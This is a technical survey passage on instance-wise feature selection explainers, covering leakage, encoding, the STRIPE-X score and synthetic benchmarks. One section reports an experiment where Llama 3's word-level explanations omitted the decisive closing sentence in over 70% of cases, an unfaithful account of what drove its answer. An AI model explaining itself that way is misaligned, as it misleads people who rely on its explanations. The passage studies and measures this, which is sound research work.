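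SUWR never hides a feature once it has revealed it, so every decision leading to a selection $S$ uses only the values of features in $S$. Changing any other value therefore does not change the probability of reaching $S$. The proof relies only on this property, so it holds for any network and training method. During training, Oosterhuis and colleagues run the process without stopping and weight the loss at each step by the probability that the selector would have stopped there.

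SUWR makes its first choice before it has seen any feature values, so it must choose with the same probabilities for every instance. It may still learn that one feature is usually the best to begin with. Oosterhuis and colleagues admit that this restriction seems counter-intuitive, and show that in one case it is unavoidable. Suppose that all combinations of values can occur and the selector must always show exactly one feature. By the theorem, the probability of showing only feature $i$ depends on $x_i$ alone. Changing $x_i$ can therefore change only this probability, but the probabilities of all the features must still add up to 1, so it cannot change either. The selector therefore picks its feature with the same probabilities for every instance.

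### How SUWR performed

The first experiment used ten independent bits and the label

$$y = (x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8 + x_9x_{10})^2.$$

Because there were only 1,024 possible instances, Oosterhuis and colleagues could closely approximate the lowest squared error that any leak-free selector can reach for a given average number of features. Under the theorem, each distinct masked input has one unknown probability, and they found the best values with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a network for tabular data that selects features in several steps) all had errors below that limit, so they must leak. SUWR's error stayed close to the limit and did not fall below it.

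TabNet predicted perfectly from two features. Each of the five products in the formula is an AND of two bits, and predicting perfectly from the selected values requires enough bits to determine all five. A leak-free selector needs 7.5 features on average to do this, as calculated below.

However, the smallest sufficient subsets contain only 6.25 features on average, and a selector that returned exactly those would also beat the leak-free limit, even though its selections would not be misleading. Beating the limit proves that a selector leaks, but only a result as extreme as TabNet's proves that the selected values cannot account for the prediction. REAL-X can beat the limit with a predictor that never learned to extract information from masks, because its selector has access to the whole instance and can choose values that happen to predict well.

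The second experiment used Syn1 to Syn6 with 10,000 training rows. The results for Syn4, averaged over five runs, show the main differences.

| Method | Switch selected | Needed features found | Selected features that were unnecessary | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 56.5% | 79.2% | 34.7% | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 56% | 91% | 10.2% | 0.792 |
| TabNet | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% | 0.789 |
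| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 0.748 |
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 0.810 |

A predictor that received exactly the needed features reached 0.818, and one that received all eleven reached 0.558. More data or better training would have raised the second score, since the eleven features include the needed ones. On all six tasks, SUWR found at least 97% of the needed features, and it selected the switch in every instance of the three tasks that have one. It learned to reveal the switch first, which makes sense because the switch determines which features to reveal next.

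Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that SUWR predicts better because a selector that can leak has more ways to overfit. The experiment does not isolate that cause, since the methods also differ in architecture and training. The results also depend on how the competing methods were tuned. REAL-X's share of unnecessary features on Syn4 was 41.9% in this experiment, compared with 10.7% in its inventors' own tests.

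On images, SUWR was compared with REAL-X and the concrete autoencoder, a global method that selects the same pixels for every image. On pictures of clothing, SUWR did better with six patches of nine pixels than the global method did with ten. On handwritten digits, SUWR and the global method were nearly equal once they selected more than thirty pixels. REAL-X did worse than the global method on both datasets.

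The order of SUWR's steps can itself be informative. For one image of a 3, the first three patches ruled out every digit except 3 and 8, and a fourth patch, which was blank, ruled out 8. When Oosterhuis and colleagues filled that patch with grey, the prediction changed to 8. Selecting in steps takes extra computation because SUWR has to run its selector again at every step.

### A leak-free selector that SUWR cannot reproduce

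SUWR cannot reproduce every leak-free selector when some combinations of values never occur. Suppose exactly one of three columns is 1 in each row, as when the columns stand for three colours. A selector that shows only the column with the 1 leaks nothing, because that value already implies the two zeros. SUWR would have to choose that column without using any of the row's values, so it could not reliably pick the right one.

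Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that this is the only kind of exception, and that SUWR can reproduce every leak-free selector if all combinations can occur. They acknowledge that their argument leaves one requirement unproved, which they could verify only for two binary features.

The conjecture fails for three. The counterexample comes from pure combinatorics, where Filmus, Hirsch and colleagues (2022), in *Irreducible Subcube Partitions*, study ways of dividing all strings of $n$ bits into blocks, each of which fixes some bits and leaves the others free. One of their examples divides the eight strings of three bits into five blocks, with a star for a free bit. We can turn it into a selector by showing exactly the bits that a block fixes:

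| Block | Instances | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | {1,2,3} |
| 111 | 111 | {1,2,3} |
| \*01 | 001, 101 | {2,3} |
| 1\*0 | 100, 110 | {1,3} |
| 01\* | 010, 011 | {1,2} |

This selector leaks nothing, because any instance that agrees with $x$ on the selected bits lies in the same block as $x$ and so gets the same mask. But SUWR cannot reproduce it. The selector always selects at least one feature, so SUWR would have to reveal a first feature before any values are known, and then keep it. Each of the three features is missing from the selection at two instances, so SUWR will be wrong at those instances, whichever feature it reveals first.

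If each block has its own label, these selections are the smallest sufficient subsets and contain 2.25 features on average, whereas SUWR needs an average of at least 2.5 to stay sufficient. This use of the partition and the two averages are independent calculations that can be checked on the eight rows. They don't affect SUWR's guarantee, but they show that avoiding leakage does not always require a blind first step.

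### Why the smallest subset can leak

In the three-bit example, the smallest sufficient subsets happen to leak no information. For the lamp with two switches in series, with all four combinations equally likely, they must leak some. The following calculation also does not come from Oosterhuis and colleagues.

At $(0,1)$ the only smallest sufficient subset is $\{1\}$, so a selector that always returns a smallest subset must choose $\{1\}$ with probability 1. By the theorem, this probability can depend only on the value of $x_1$, which is also 0 at $(0,0)$, so the selector must choose $\{1\}$ with probability 1 there too. But by the same argument from $(1,0)$, it must choose $\{2\}$ with probability 1 at $(0,0)$, which is a contradiction.

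To find the best compromise, let $a$ be the probability of showing only the first switch when it is down, and $b$ the probability of showing only the second when it is down. The selector must show both switches in all other cases to stay sufficient.

| Instance | Average number of features, leak-free | Smallest sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | $2 - a - b$ | 1 |
| (0,1) | $2 - a$ | 1 |
| (1,0) | $2 - b$ | 1 |
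| (1,1) | 2 | 2 |

The average is $2 - (a+b)/2$. At $(0,0)$ the two probabilities belong to different masks, so $a + b$ is at most 1 and the lowest possible average is 1.5, compared with 1.25 for the smallest subsets. A selector reaches 1.5 if it reads one switch and then reads the other only if the first is up, as SUWR would. The label in the ten-bit experiment contains five such pairs, which gives the averages of 7.5 and 6.25.

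In this conflict, the smallest subsets leak information about hidden features, not the label. A selector that always picks a sufficient subset $S$ cannot leak a noise-free label, because the values $x_S$ already determine it. But if the selector breaks the tie at $(0,0)$ in favour of the first switch, it shows the second switch alone only at $(1,0)$. Anyone who knows the rule and sees only that the second switch is down can then infer that the first is up.

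### Whether hidden values must stay hidden

One of the two reasons Oosterhuis and colleagues give for forbidding feature leakage is that leaving out a feature is supposed to exclude its value. If readers can reconstruct that value, as in their example of two added features where the mask revealed everything, the selection conveys more information than its length suggests. This argument has force wherever someone presents a selection as the complete information behind a prediction. That description is accurate for SUWR but not for a selector that read the entire record before deciding what to show.

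Their other reason is that feature leakage implies label leakage when features and labels are correlated, so preventing label leakage requires preventing feature leakage. This is not true in general. The two-switch selector just described leaks a feature but never the label, although both switches are correlated with the lamp.

A better reason to ban feature leakage is that good prediction then once again shows that the selected features are sufficient. Suppose a selector leaks no label information, and a predictor using its masked inputs reaches the lowest loss achievable from all the features. Then $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x_S, M = S) = p(y \mid x_S)$, which is INVASE's target. If the selector also leaks no feature information, it returns $S$ with the same probability at every completion of $x_S$. The equation must then hold at every completion, so $S$ is sufficient in the stronger sense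 of Afchar and colleagues.

In the example of two bits with label probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, a selector could show nothing when the bits differ and both bits when they agree. Its selections would determine the probabilities exactly without leaking the label. The empty selection would still be a poor explanation for a probability of 0.5, because it works only by revealing that the bits differ.

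The case for tolerating feature leakage rests on what people want from a rationale. Suppose a lamp is wired to 20 switches in series and exactly one switch is down. An electrician asked why the lamp is off would name that switch and nothing else. Let $a_k$ be the probability that a leak-free selector names switch $k$ alone when $k$ is down. When all 20 switches are down, all these probabilities apply at once, and they sum to at most 1 because the selector can name only one switch alone. So over the 20 instances with one switch down, a leak-free selector names only the faulty switch in at most 5% of cases on average. This holds however rarely all 20 switches are down, as long as it can happen.

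The electrician's answer also suggests that the other switches are up, but it is no less true or complete as a reason. When a selection is offered as the reason for one outcome, it seems enough to require that it be sufficient and not leak the label. The stricter condition is worth imposing when the selection has to show all the information available to the predictor, or when the evidence that the selection is sufficient comes from a jointly trained predictor.

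### Encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, forbid only extra information about the label. Let $E_S$ be 1 if the selector returns $S$ and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, for a set of masks and values $(S, x_S)$ that together have positive probability,

$$Y \not\perp E_S \mid X_S = x_S.$$

A selector encodes when, among instances that share the selected values, knowing whether it chose $S$ still helps predict the label. Puli and colleagues prove that this requires that the selected values not determine whether the selector returns $S$, and that the label's probabilities differ depending on whether it does. For a selector that computes one mask per instance from the features, encoding is the same as label leakage. A mask driven by irrelevant noise leaks that noise but does not encode, and neither does a constant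 mask.

They distinguish three types of encoding explanation:

- Position-based encoding uses the location of the selected feature as a signal. An explanation might show a patient's height when the full record points to pneumonia and hair colour when it points to a cold.
- Prediction-based encoding works out the answer first and then shows whatever seems to support it. Suppose a review says that the reviewer's day was "terrible" but the movie was "not great". The explanation reads "not great", concludes that the review is negative, and shows "terrible", because that word in that position more often goes with a negative review.
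- Marginal encoding shows the features that matter on one branch and hides the switch that selected the branch.

Puli and colleagues say that explanations that do not encode reveal all the informative inputs they depend on. This holds only for information that the selected values do not already supply. For example, at $(1,0)$ the two-switch selector returns the second switch because the first is up. This explanation does not encode anything, even though the reader never sees the first switch.

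### Which scores detect encoding

Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector if no encoding explanation can reach the best possible score, and a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. They test existing scores on three independent, equally likely bits $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label copies $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, but is wrong one time in ten. A marginally encoding explanation shows only the bit that the label copies. The probability of label 1 is 0.7 given only that $a = 1$, and rises to 0.9 given that the selector also chose to show $a$.

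Two of the scores, ROAR and FRESH, remove the selected features and measure how badly a model predicts from the rest. Once $a$ is removed, the switch $c$ and the irrelevant bit $b$ carry no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets a perfect score from both, which means neither is even a weak detector.

EVAL-X is a weak detector when it uses the log loss. An explanation gets the best score only if every selection meets INVASE's target, and in that case the mask adds no information. But EVAL-X is not a strong detector. The encoding explanation scores −0.44 (in natural logarithms, where higher is better), while always showing $c$ scores −0.69, the same as a fifty-fifty guess. If the selector may show only one feature, no explanation scores higher than the encoding one.

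EVAL-X can miss encoding altogether if it uses accuracy instead of log loss. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 lead to the same guess, so hiding the switch does not reduce accuracy in this example.

STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_S; Y \mid X_S = x_S)\big].$$

The expectation is the average information that the choice of $S$ adds about the label, and it is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. It can be estimated by training another model to guess whether the selector chose $S$, with and without knowledge of the label. An explanation that does not encode cannot score below $-H(Y)$, the score obtained by predicting from label frequencies alone, so any lower score is a sign of encoding.

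The scores were tested on images made of four patches, two of solid colour and two showing a cat or a dog. The colour of the upper solid patch decides which animal patch determines the label. ROAR's score is the log loss when predicting the label from the remaining patches. The negative entropy of the label, $-H(Y)$, is −0.69.

| Explanation | Encodes | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
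| Colour and the animal that counts | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

EVAL-X ranks two encoding explanations above the one that always shows the lower animal, and STRIPE-X reverses that order. Puli and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 20 because that value separated known cases. With a weight of 10, marginal encoding would have scored about −0.64, and the threshold would not have caught it.

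They prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough weight $\alpha$ ranks them correctly. The required $\alpha$ grows as the amount of encoding shrinks. With continuous features, an explanation can encode on an arbitrarily small share of instances, so no fixed $\alpha$ makes STRIPE-X a strong detector in every case. This seems a minor loss, because strong detection requires ranking a useless constant mask above an excellent explanation with a trace of encoding, which few users would want.

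Puli and colleagues also ran REAL-X on these images, allowing it to select only one patch. The selected patch left out the colour in every image. One patch could not have included both the colour and an animal, so the limit explains this omission at least as much as the method does.

### Explanations written by a language model

Puli and colleagues then looked for encoding in explanations not designed to encode. They generated 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for a movie. Each review ended with either a sentence that left the adjectives as they were or an instruction to reverse them. They asked the language model Llama 3 to identify the sentiment about the movie and the words that explained it.

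A faithful explanation has to include the closing sentence, because that sentence determines which adjective describes the movie. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 showed marginal encoding by selecting the adjective that described the movie and leaving out the closing sentence. For example, it selected "hollow" when the day was "resplendent" and the movie "hollow", and switched to "resplendent" when the closing sentence reversed the two.

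On the five most common selections, the EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the choice of words carried an estimated 0.114 units of extra information. With $\alpha = 20$, the STRIPE-X score is −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. But $\alpha$ also multiplies any error in the information estimate by 20, so the direct count of missing sentences is more convincing evidence.

The prompt told Llama 3 to include all the words it had looked at and to select as few words as possible. The model may have put the second instruction ahead of the first. The experiment shows that a plain request for completeness can fail, but it covers only one model, one prompt and one artificial kind of review, so it does not show how often language models encode in general. Puli and colleagues suggest searching over prompts or fine-tuning the model, using STRIPE-X as a guide.

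### Explanations computed for a chosen class

So far the selector has seen only the features. Many popular scoring methods, including SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, also take a class as input and return the evidence for that class. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call such methods class-dependent. They prove that if the class is the true label, the selected features can appear to predict the label better than all the features together.

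The example of two bits with label probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 shows this. At $(0,1)$ the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose the selector shows the second bit when the label is 1 and the first bit when it is 0. Either way, $p(y \mid x_S)$ gives the true label a probability of 0.7, although both bits together give it only 0.5. Training the predictor on random masks does not prevent this, because the selector is hiding evidence against the true label rather than sending a code.

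In one clinical example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. The notes include the phrase "denies chest pain". If the explanation omits "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

Using the model's predicted class instead of the true label removes part of the problem. The prediction is a function of the features, so the explanation depends on the features alone. Jethani and colleagues prove that such an explanation can no longer predict the label better, on average, than the full set of features. It can still make the predicted class look too likely in individual cases. If a model predicts a 52% risk of death for a patient and the explanation highlights only the passages that point to death, a hurried doctor will miss nearly equal evidence for survival.

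They recommend distribution-aware methods, which compare the probabilities of all the classes before and after hiding features, and favour selections that change them little. Their two proposed methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They also prove that, among attribution methods that do not use the true label, the one with the best log loss averaged over selections of every size is distribution-aware. Comparing all the classes removes the bias towards one class, but it does not guarantee that a short selection is free of encoding. REAL-X is distribution-aware by their definition, yet its selection still left out the colour when it was limited to one patch.

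## How methods perform when the correct selection is known

Tests of prediction, containment and leakage can expose a bad selection even when the correct one is unknown, but measuring how often a method is right requires tasks with known answers. Afchar and colleagues built 2,000 such tasks and ran 17 methods and variants on them. INVASE came last on the harder 1,000. Ellinson and colleagues ran INVASE on Syn1 to Syn6 and found it among the best. Both results can be right because the two studies used different tasks, tuning and scoring.

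### Cubes with missing corners

In the cube tasks of Afchar and colleagues, neighbouring corners have opposite labels, so every corner of a complete cube needs all of the cube's features. Deleting corners at random changes this. Suppose a cube with three features keeps only one corner and its three neighbours:

| Corner | Label | Correct selection |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | {1,2,3} |
| (1,0,0) | 1 | {1} |
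| (0,1,0) | 1 | {2} |
| (0,0,1) | 1 | {3} |

The first feature now has the value 1 at only one corner, so this value alone determines the label there. The corner (0,0,0) still needs all three features, because each separates it from a different neighbour.

A full task combines several of these cubes, each spanning its own subset of the features and using values found in no other cube. Tasks have 2 to 11 features, which gives up to 2,048 candidate subsets per corner. In 1,000 of the tasks, every corner needs exactly one feature, and in the other 1,000 the number varies.

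Finally, Afchar and colleagues replace each corner with a cloud of normally distributed points, typically with a standard deviation of half the smallest gap between values. The clouds overlap, so the labels become uncertain, but one can still compute their probabilities exactly. At the centre of each cloud, the methods must recover the selection that was correct before the noise was added.

This noise can make even a method with perfect information fail. In the example above, where neighbours are one gap apart, each cloud neighbouring the corner (0,0,0) is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ times as dense there as the corner's own cloud. Even with all three features known, the correct label has a probability of only $1/(1+3e^{-2}) \approx 0.71$. The best cutoff in the tuning tasks was about 0.76, so no subset of features reaches it at that corner.

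### Which methods found the right subset

For six of the methods, the table shows the share of corners where each returned the correct subset and how often its selections on the multi-feature tasks passed the containment test.

| Method | Correct, one-feature tasks | Correct, multi-feature tasks | Passed containment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| attr-GA∞M | 100% | 81.7% | 92.9% |
| Shapley, conditional expectations | 100% | 74.3% | 79.5% |
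| Gradient | 33.5% | 26.5% | 61.6% |
| L2X | 51.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| SHAP, baseline approximation | 23.1% | 15.7% | 23.7% |
| INVASE | 26.5% | 7.4% | 61.3% |

attr-GA∞M scores every subset of features by the probability of the most common class and returns the smallest subset above a cutoff. The name refers to generalized additive models, which add up functions of single features, extended here to combinations of any size. The two Shapley methods differ only in how they handle missing features: the first takes conditional expectations of the output, while the SHAP variant fills in average values.

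Afchar and colleagues call their measure "standard accuracy". It must require the whole subset to match, since otherwise tossing a coin for each feature would score 50%.

attr-GA∞M unsurprisingly does well, because it directly applies the relaxed definition of sufficiency. Its score of 81.7% mainly shows how well that definition, with one cutoff for all tasks, tolerates noise. It also used exact conditional probabilities, as did most of the other methods in some form, but L2X and INVASE had to learn theirs from samples. Restricting the search to single features lowers the score on multi-feature tasks to 24.5%. Allowing pairs raises it to 52.5%, triples to 74.1% and sets of four to 81.2%, so larger subsets add almost nothing.

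For the one-feature tasks, Afchar and colleagues also scored only each method's top-ranked feature, which separates ranking errors from cutoff errors but relies on knowing that one feature is enough. The gradient method's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 87.8%, so it usually ranked the right feature first but selected others too. SHAP reached only 37.9% and INVASE 35.5%. Guessing would score about 20% if the corners were spread evenly over the ten dimensions, so these two methods did better than chance but still ranked a wrong feature first most of the time.

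### A high pass rate with few correct answers

Across the 17 methods, the correlation between passing the containment test and selecting correctly is 0.88. Afchar and colleagues see this as strong evidence that well-structured selections tend to be better.

The correlation comes largely from a gap between two groups of methods. Seven methods, all of which evaluate combinations of features, were right in more than half of the cases and passed in 64% to 93%. The other ten were right in less than 30%. Among those ten, the published figures give a correlation of only 0.18, but excluding INVASE alone raises it to 0.79.

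INVASE and the gradient method pass about equally often, but the gradient method finds the correct subset more than three times as often. L2X finds the correct subset three times as often as INVASE but has a lower pass rate, so choosing between them by pass rate would favour INVASE. Training a selector to maximise the pass rate would reward it for returning nearly the same mask for every instance.

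The published results do not show exactly how INVASE passed so often. Afchar and colleagues report that it selected almost all features under small penalties, and they chose a penalty of 0.01, the second smallest of the eight they tried. Nearly constant masks like these could explain the pass rate. But Afchar and colleagues also report very sparse masks that followed the labels, and the earlier staircase code showed that such masks can pass in half of the rows.

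### The same methods on Syn1 to Syn6

Ellinson and colleagues compared eight methods, training on 10,000 rows and testing on another 10,000. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of needed features found, and the second is the percentage of selected features that were unnecessary. Both are medians of 20 runs.

| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
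| Hide&Seek | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 |
| INVASE | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 |
| REAL-X | 100 / 9 | 100 / 4 | 82 / 1 | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 |
| SHAP | 64 / 36 | 95 / 5 | 92 / 8 | 72 / 38 | 74 / 38 | 72 / 28 |
| LIME | 19 / 81 | 100 / 0 | 96 / 4 | 54 / 51 | 50 / 54 | 51 / 49 |
| L2X | 30 / 70 | 75 / 25 | 43 / 57 | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 |
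| Random forest | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 67 / 40 | 67 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Lasso | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 75 / 25 | 58 / 55 | 56 / 50 | 60 / 40 |

Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-X determine how many features to return. Ellinson and colleagues set this number for the other five methods, using two features for Syn1, four for Syn2 and Syn3, and five for the remaining datasets.

A random forest, which averages many decision trees, ranks the features once for the whole dataset. That is enough for a perfect score on Syn1 to Syn3, where every instance needs the same features. On Syn4 and Syn5, its scores exactly match those of a fixed list containing the switch $X_{11}$ and the four other features of the second formula. This list is perfect when $X_{11}$ is at least zero. When $X_{11}$ is negative, it contains one of the three needed features and four unnecessary ones. On average, the list finds 67%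 of the needed features, and 40% of the features it returns are unnecessary. On Syn6, any fixed list containing the switch and four other relevant features finds 60% of the needed features on average, as the forest does.

L2X's low scores seem to come largely from too little training data. With a million rows, it found 100% of the needed features on Syn1 and Syn2 and 85% on Syn3. *Learning to Explain* had also ranked L2X among the best methods on an XOR task.

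### Why the results for INVASE disagree

Other experiments support the better results for INVASE. Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it selected 91%, 76% and 89% of the needed features on Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) reports 98.6% on Syn4, 82.1% on Syn5 and perfect selections on Syn1 to Syn3. Missing the switch means missing at least a fifth of an instance's needed features, so at 98.6% INVASE missed it in at most 7% of instances. This is surprising, because INVASE missed the switch in about half of instances in the runs of Ellinson and colleagues.

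The results differ partly because the scoring differs. Ellinson and colleagues give credit for each needed feature, whereas Afchar and colleagues count the whole selection as wrong if one is missing. INVASE left out the switch in about half of the instances in Ellinson and colleagues' runs, so at most about half of its selections on Syn4 to Syn6 can have been completely right. The comparison is then between roughly 50% and 7.4%, still a large gap. On Syn1 and Syn2, the stricter scoring would hardly change INVASE's result.

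The sparsity penalty can also greatly affect the results. Ellinson and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1, as the original INVASE paper did for the same tasks. Choosing the penalty with the best predictive performance would have made the selections worse. They also added 89 noise features to the tasks, for a total of 100 features. On Syn1, INVASE then had an F1 score of 0 with the penalty chosen by ordinary tuning, 1.2, and 100 with a penalty of 0.6.

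Afchar and colleagues used one penalty value for all their tasks, although they saw that INVASE's performance varied widely between tasks. They had chosen this value by checking selections on 100 separate tasks against known answers, which users with real data don't have. None of the eight values they tried, from 0.005 to 1, gave mostly correct selections, so a poor choice within that range cannot explain the failure. However, they did not test whether tuning the penalty for each task would have helped.

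The remaining explanations are conjectures. Afchar and colleagues suspect that INVASE encoded the labels in its masks. This is plausible because the cube tasks, apart from the overlap between clouds, meet the conditions under which Jethani and colleagues proved that the best selector keeps at most one feature. Even on the one-feature tasks, encoding the label would take fewer features on average than the correct selection, because INVASE could select one feature for one label and none for the other. In Syn1 to Syn6 the labels are much noisier, so a code has to convey a probability. But nobody scored INVASE's selections on the cube tasks with a predictor that could not infer the label from the mask, and Afchar and colleagues did not vary the noise to test whether it mattered.

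The cube tasks also require a more complicated selector. On Syn4 to Syn6, the selector only has to check the sign of $X_{11}$, but on the cubes it has to identify which cube and which corner an instance came from. Interactions between many features may add to the difficulty, but they cannot explain why INVASE also did badly where one feature was enough. Too little data is an unlikely cause, since training could draw up to 25.6 million samples per task, compared with 10,000 rows for Syn1 to Syn6.

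The rule for deciding which features were selected also differed. Ellinson and colleagues counted a feature as selected if its probability exceeded one half. Afchar and colleagues kept every feature that scored more than 0.55 times the highest score at that instance. This second rule always returns at least one feature, even if INVASE gives every feature a low probability. Afchar and colleagues report no results under the usual rule, so the effect of using theirs instead is unknown.

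### From formulas to images and text

Small changes to a synthetic task can reverse how methods rank. On Syn6 with 11 features, Hide&Seek found more of the needed features than INVASE and selected fewer unnecessary ones. With 100 features, Hide&Seek had an F1 score of 70, compared with 84 for INVASE. On Syn4, Hide&Seek still scored higher than INVASE, 66 to 53, but REAL-X scored 68.

Afchar and colleagues reasonably argue that failure under such ideal conditions should worry anyone who plans to use a method on real data. But their tasks are unusually hard in one respect: in an intact cube with more than one dimension, no feature is informative without all the others. A method that fails on these tasks may still work on data where most features have some effect of their own.

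The correct selection is usually unknown for real images and medical records, so researchers have to judge whether a selection is plausible. Ellinson and colleagues trained five methods to tell handwritten 3s from 8s and looked at the patches each one marked. Only Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left side of the digit, where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open. This selection is sensible, but other strokes may also be sufficient to tell the digits apart. In breast cancer data with 100 genes, Hide&Seek, INVASE, REAL-X and SHAP all ranked *ESR1* and *CCNB2* highest. Earlier research had linked both genes to the disease, which supports the ranking over all patients but cannot confirm the selection for any individual patient.

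An answer key derived from the data can also be wrong about a trained model. In the staircase example, a model may compute the lamp's state from $X_1$ and $X_4$, and a key that lists $X_1$ and $X_2$ would then count a correct explanation of that model as wrong. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models whose use of each feature is known. The key is then reliable, but a handcrafted model may behave quite differently from a large network trained on data.

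Several benchmarks from 2026 still use trained networks but are designed to make the mismatch unlikely. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. The background does not help predict the shape, so highlighting it is an error. But the key marks the whole shape, and a corner and part of an edge may be enough to identify a triangle. Comparing a selection with the key can therefore show that it is in the wrong place, but not that it is larger than necessary.

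*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) applies the same idea to time series by adding a distinctive signal to a background and recording where the signal starts and ends. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), published six months later, reports that its authors knew of no such framework for time series. It also finds that many tabular benchmarks define relevance only for the whole dataset, so they are unsuitable for testing instance-wise selection.

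Benchmarks with a separate answer for each instance may still define correctness differently. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses 5,000 rows with 20 features and trains one network per dataset. In its linear task, a feature's true score is proportional to its weight times its distance from the average. A feature at its average value therefore scores zero, even if changing it would change the label. In the other tasks, the true score is the slope multiplied by the feature's value. Afchar and colleagues tested this product as a method, and it recovered 22.6% of the correct subsets on their multi-feature tasks. The method that *AGOP-IxG* proposes is also based on gradients, so these true scores may favour it.

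Exact answers are even harder to get for text. Afchar and colleagues had at most 2,048 subsets and could compute the label probability for each. A film review of 231 words has about $3 \times 10^{69}$ subsets, and nobody knows the distribution of the missing words given the ones that remain. Researchers can plant a decisive sentence in artificial reviews, as Puli and colleagues did, and check whether a language model includes it in its explanation. This check doesn't show which words determine the model's answer to an ordinary review.
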